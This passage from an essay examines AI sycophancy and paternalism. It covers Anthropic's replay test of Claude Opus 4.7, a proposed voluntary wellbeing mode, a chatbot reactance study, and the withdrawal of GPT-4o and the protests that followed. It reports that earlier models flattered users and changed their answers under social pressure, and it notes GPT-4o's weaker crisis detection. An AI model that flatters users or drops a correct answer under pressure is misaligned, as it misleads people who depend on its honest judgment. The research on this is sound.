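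To test the new models, the researchers took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and also improved on other topics. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, and an earlier model changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said that the messages weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

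Anthropic acknowledges that many things change between models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. The test may also overstate the improvement. If Opus 4.6 happened to do badly in some of the chosen conversations, almost any successor would look better in a replay. In the same way, GPT-4o looked better when researchers replayed harmful conversations than it had in the originals.

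A classifier that rewards keeping to a position could also count it as a failure when Claude rightly changes its answer because of new evidence, such as the father's bank statements. The study measured what Claude wrote, not what happened to users afterward, so it shows that a company can train against unwarranted agreement but not yet that doing so leaves people better off.

### A wellbeing mode that users choose

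Anderson and colleagues mainly propose that developers offer at least one widely available, voluntary mode that they optimize for long-term wellbeing. Users could choose a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it or change modes. It would also point out patterns such as repeated reassurance seeking and ask whether the user wanted a different kind of help.

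This differs from an ordinary style setting because the developer would train and test the mode on later outcomes, not just adjust its tone. It would also limit harm to other people, so the sister's interests would count.

One objection is that preference training already gives most people what they want, and that an assistant concerned with their wellbeing would be intrusive and preachy. Anderson and colleagues reply that the ordinary mode would still exist. Another objection is that long-term outcomes are too noisy to measure, or that measuring them would invade people's privacy. Anderson and colleagues answer that follow-ups should be voluntary and minimal, and that companies already optimize for engagement, which also shapes people's lives but is not audited by anyone. Others might prefer to change only the product rather than the training, for example by adding reminders and warnings.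 Anderson and colleagues think such features would constantly work against a model trained to please.

The most serious objection is paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. Proponents respond that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and be able to leave, although they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. How paternalistic the assistant is also depends on what it does. If it declines to say "you did the right thing", the user is still free to keep the sister blocked. Secretly classifying that user as vulnerable and changing the replies they receive is more intrusive, even if the replies are kinder, because the user has no chance to object.

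A voluntary mode largely avoids having to guess what people want on reflection, because they state it themselves. Someone could turn on coaching in the morning, knowing they will want reassurance at night. But if they can turn it off in one click, they may do so that night. Delaying the change by a few hours might help, though it would somewhat limit their freedom. The larger weakness is that people who don't realize they are seeking reassurance, and think they are simply asking a question, won't turn the mode on.

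### How people react to correction

Overriding can fail if people resent it. Psychologists use the term reactance for the resistance people feel when something seems to threaten their freedom to choose. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 people imagined planning to do something inadvisable, such as eating an unhealthy meal or watering the garden with a hose, and told a chatbot about it. The chatbot answered in one of three styles:

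| Style | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Direct | "You should not use a hosepipe." |
| Polite | "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal…?" |
| Hesitant, with apparent slips | "Oh, watering with the hose, hmm I mean…" |

The direct chatbot provoked more reactance and left people less inclined to follow its advice. The polite one made them less angry, threatened their freedom less and was generally the most persuasive, but people found it boring. The hesitant one came between the other two in persuasiveness, and people found it more surprising and funnier.

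These results suggest that the blunt reply would be a poor way to get the user to call their sister. They are less informative about the warm-candid reply, because the polite chatbot mostly suggested alternatives without saying that the person was wrong. *ELEPHANT* might well count that as indirectness and therefore as sycophancy. Cox and colleagues also used imaginary decisions about things like meals and garden hoses. People may be much more sensitive about their families, or they may welcome a frank answer when they have asked whether they were right.

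Suppose, in the targeting example, that everyone who wants endorsement and doesn't get it also loses half a point from annoyance. Withholding it from all of them then averages −0.275 instead of 0, and the average for targeting with the detector falls by about half, from +0.16 to about +0.08. Targeting is still the best of the four policies, but the developer would gain by making disagreement kinder.

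Some users would lose more than others if an assistant withheld endorsement. Anthropic found users who said they were asking Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, and several of the people Hobbs and colleagues surveyed had nobody else who would affirm them. An assistant can still offer these users plenty of sympathy, so they needn't lose all their comfort. But sometimes endorsement is also right. A young person whose parents have thrown them out for being gay may need to hear that they did nothing wrong, and an assistant that learned to stay neutral whenever it had heard only one side would let them down badly.

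### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The largest protest against losing a chatbot's manner was over GPT-4o, whose April 2025 update OpenAI had withdrawn because it was too flattering. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes what happened later. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then brought it back after users objected. In September, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had picked. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

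Switching models in emotional conversations is overriding in the full sense, because OpenAI acted against the user's explicit choice when they probably cared most about it. Retiring GPT-4o is a less clear case. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models now offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It didn't give users' wellbeing as a reason. However, Wu notes that OpenAI had earlier presented lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that the company also faced several wrongful death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o.

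Few people used GPT-4o by the end, but some of them cared about it a great deal. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, according to Small. In a press release, the #keep4o movement (2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust". Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the movement's hashtag over eight months. The posters' reasons for keeping the model included the relationship people had built with it through long use, and doubts about whether its successors were adequate replacements.

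*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first protest, in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote that the model had saved them from anxiety and depression. Another compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent yanking the plate away" and insisting that it knew what the child wanted better than the child did.

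That complaint is about the override itself, and Lai found some evidence that it was distinct from grief. Of the posts that described the change in coercive terms, such as "forced", 52% demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The posts with coercive language were no more likely to express grief or attachment. Only 31 posts used such strong language, and the full sample of 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, so the exact figures are uncertain. But they suggest that a developer could reduce some of the anger by giving people notice, reasons and alternatives, even if this did nothing for their sense of loss.

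These protests also count against the premise that people wouldn't stand by their choice on reflection. Many of the protesters had thought about what GPT-4o did for them and publicly defended it. Their attachment may have distorted their judgment, but if a developer treats every defense of a choice as a sign of distorted judgment, the premise becomes impossible to disprove.

Did the newer models really have less empathy? Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted conversations five times each with GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models, and had a language model score the replies out of 10:

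| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Empathy scores did not differ significantly. GPT-5-mini was better at recognizing danger but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In a conversation with a minor who was harming themselves, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for detecting the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. A developer who kept GPT-4o available because users loved it would also have kept its weaker crisis detection.

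The test doesn't show that users imagined the change. Keeman and Keeman instructed all three models to be warm, which may have hidden differences in their usual manner. They also tested small successors instead of the main GPT-5 model, and the API version of GPT-4o, which may have differed from the one in ChatGPT. Scores were close to the top of the scale, which left little room for differences, and the language model that graded empathy may have missed whatever made people feel that GPT-4o understood them.

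Overriding may also send people to other chatbots. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who built their own replacements in response to the model's retirement. A homemade version might comfort them just as well, but there probably wouldn't be a company checking whether it detects when they are in danger.
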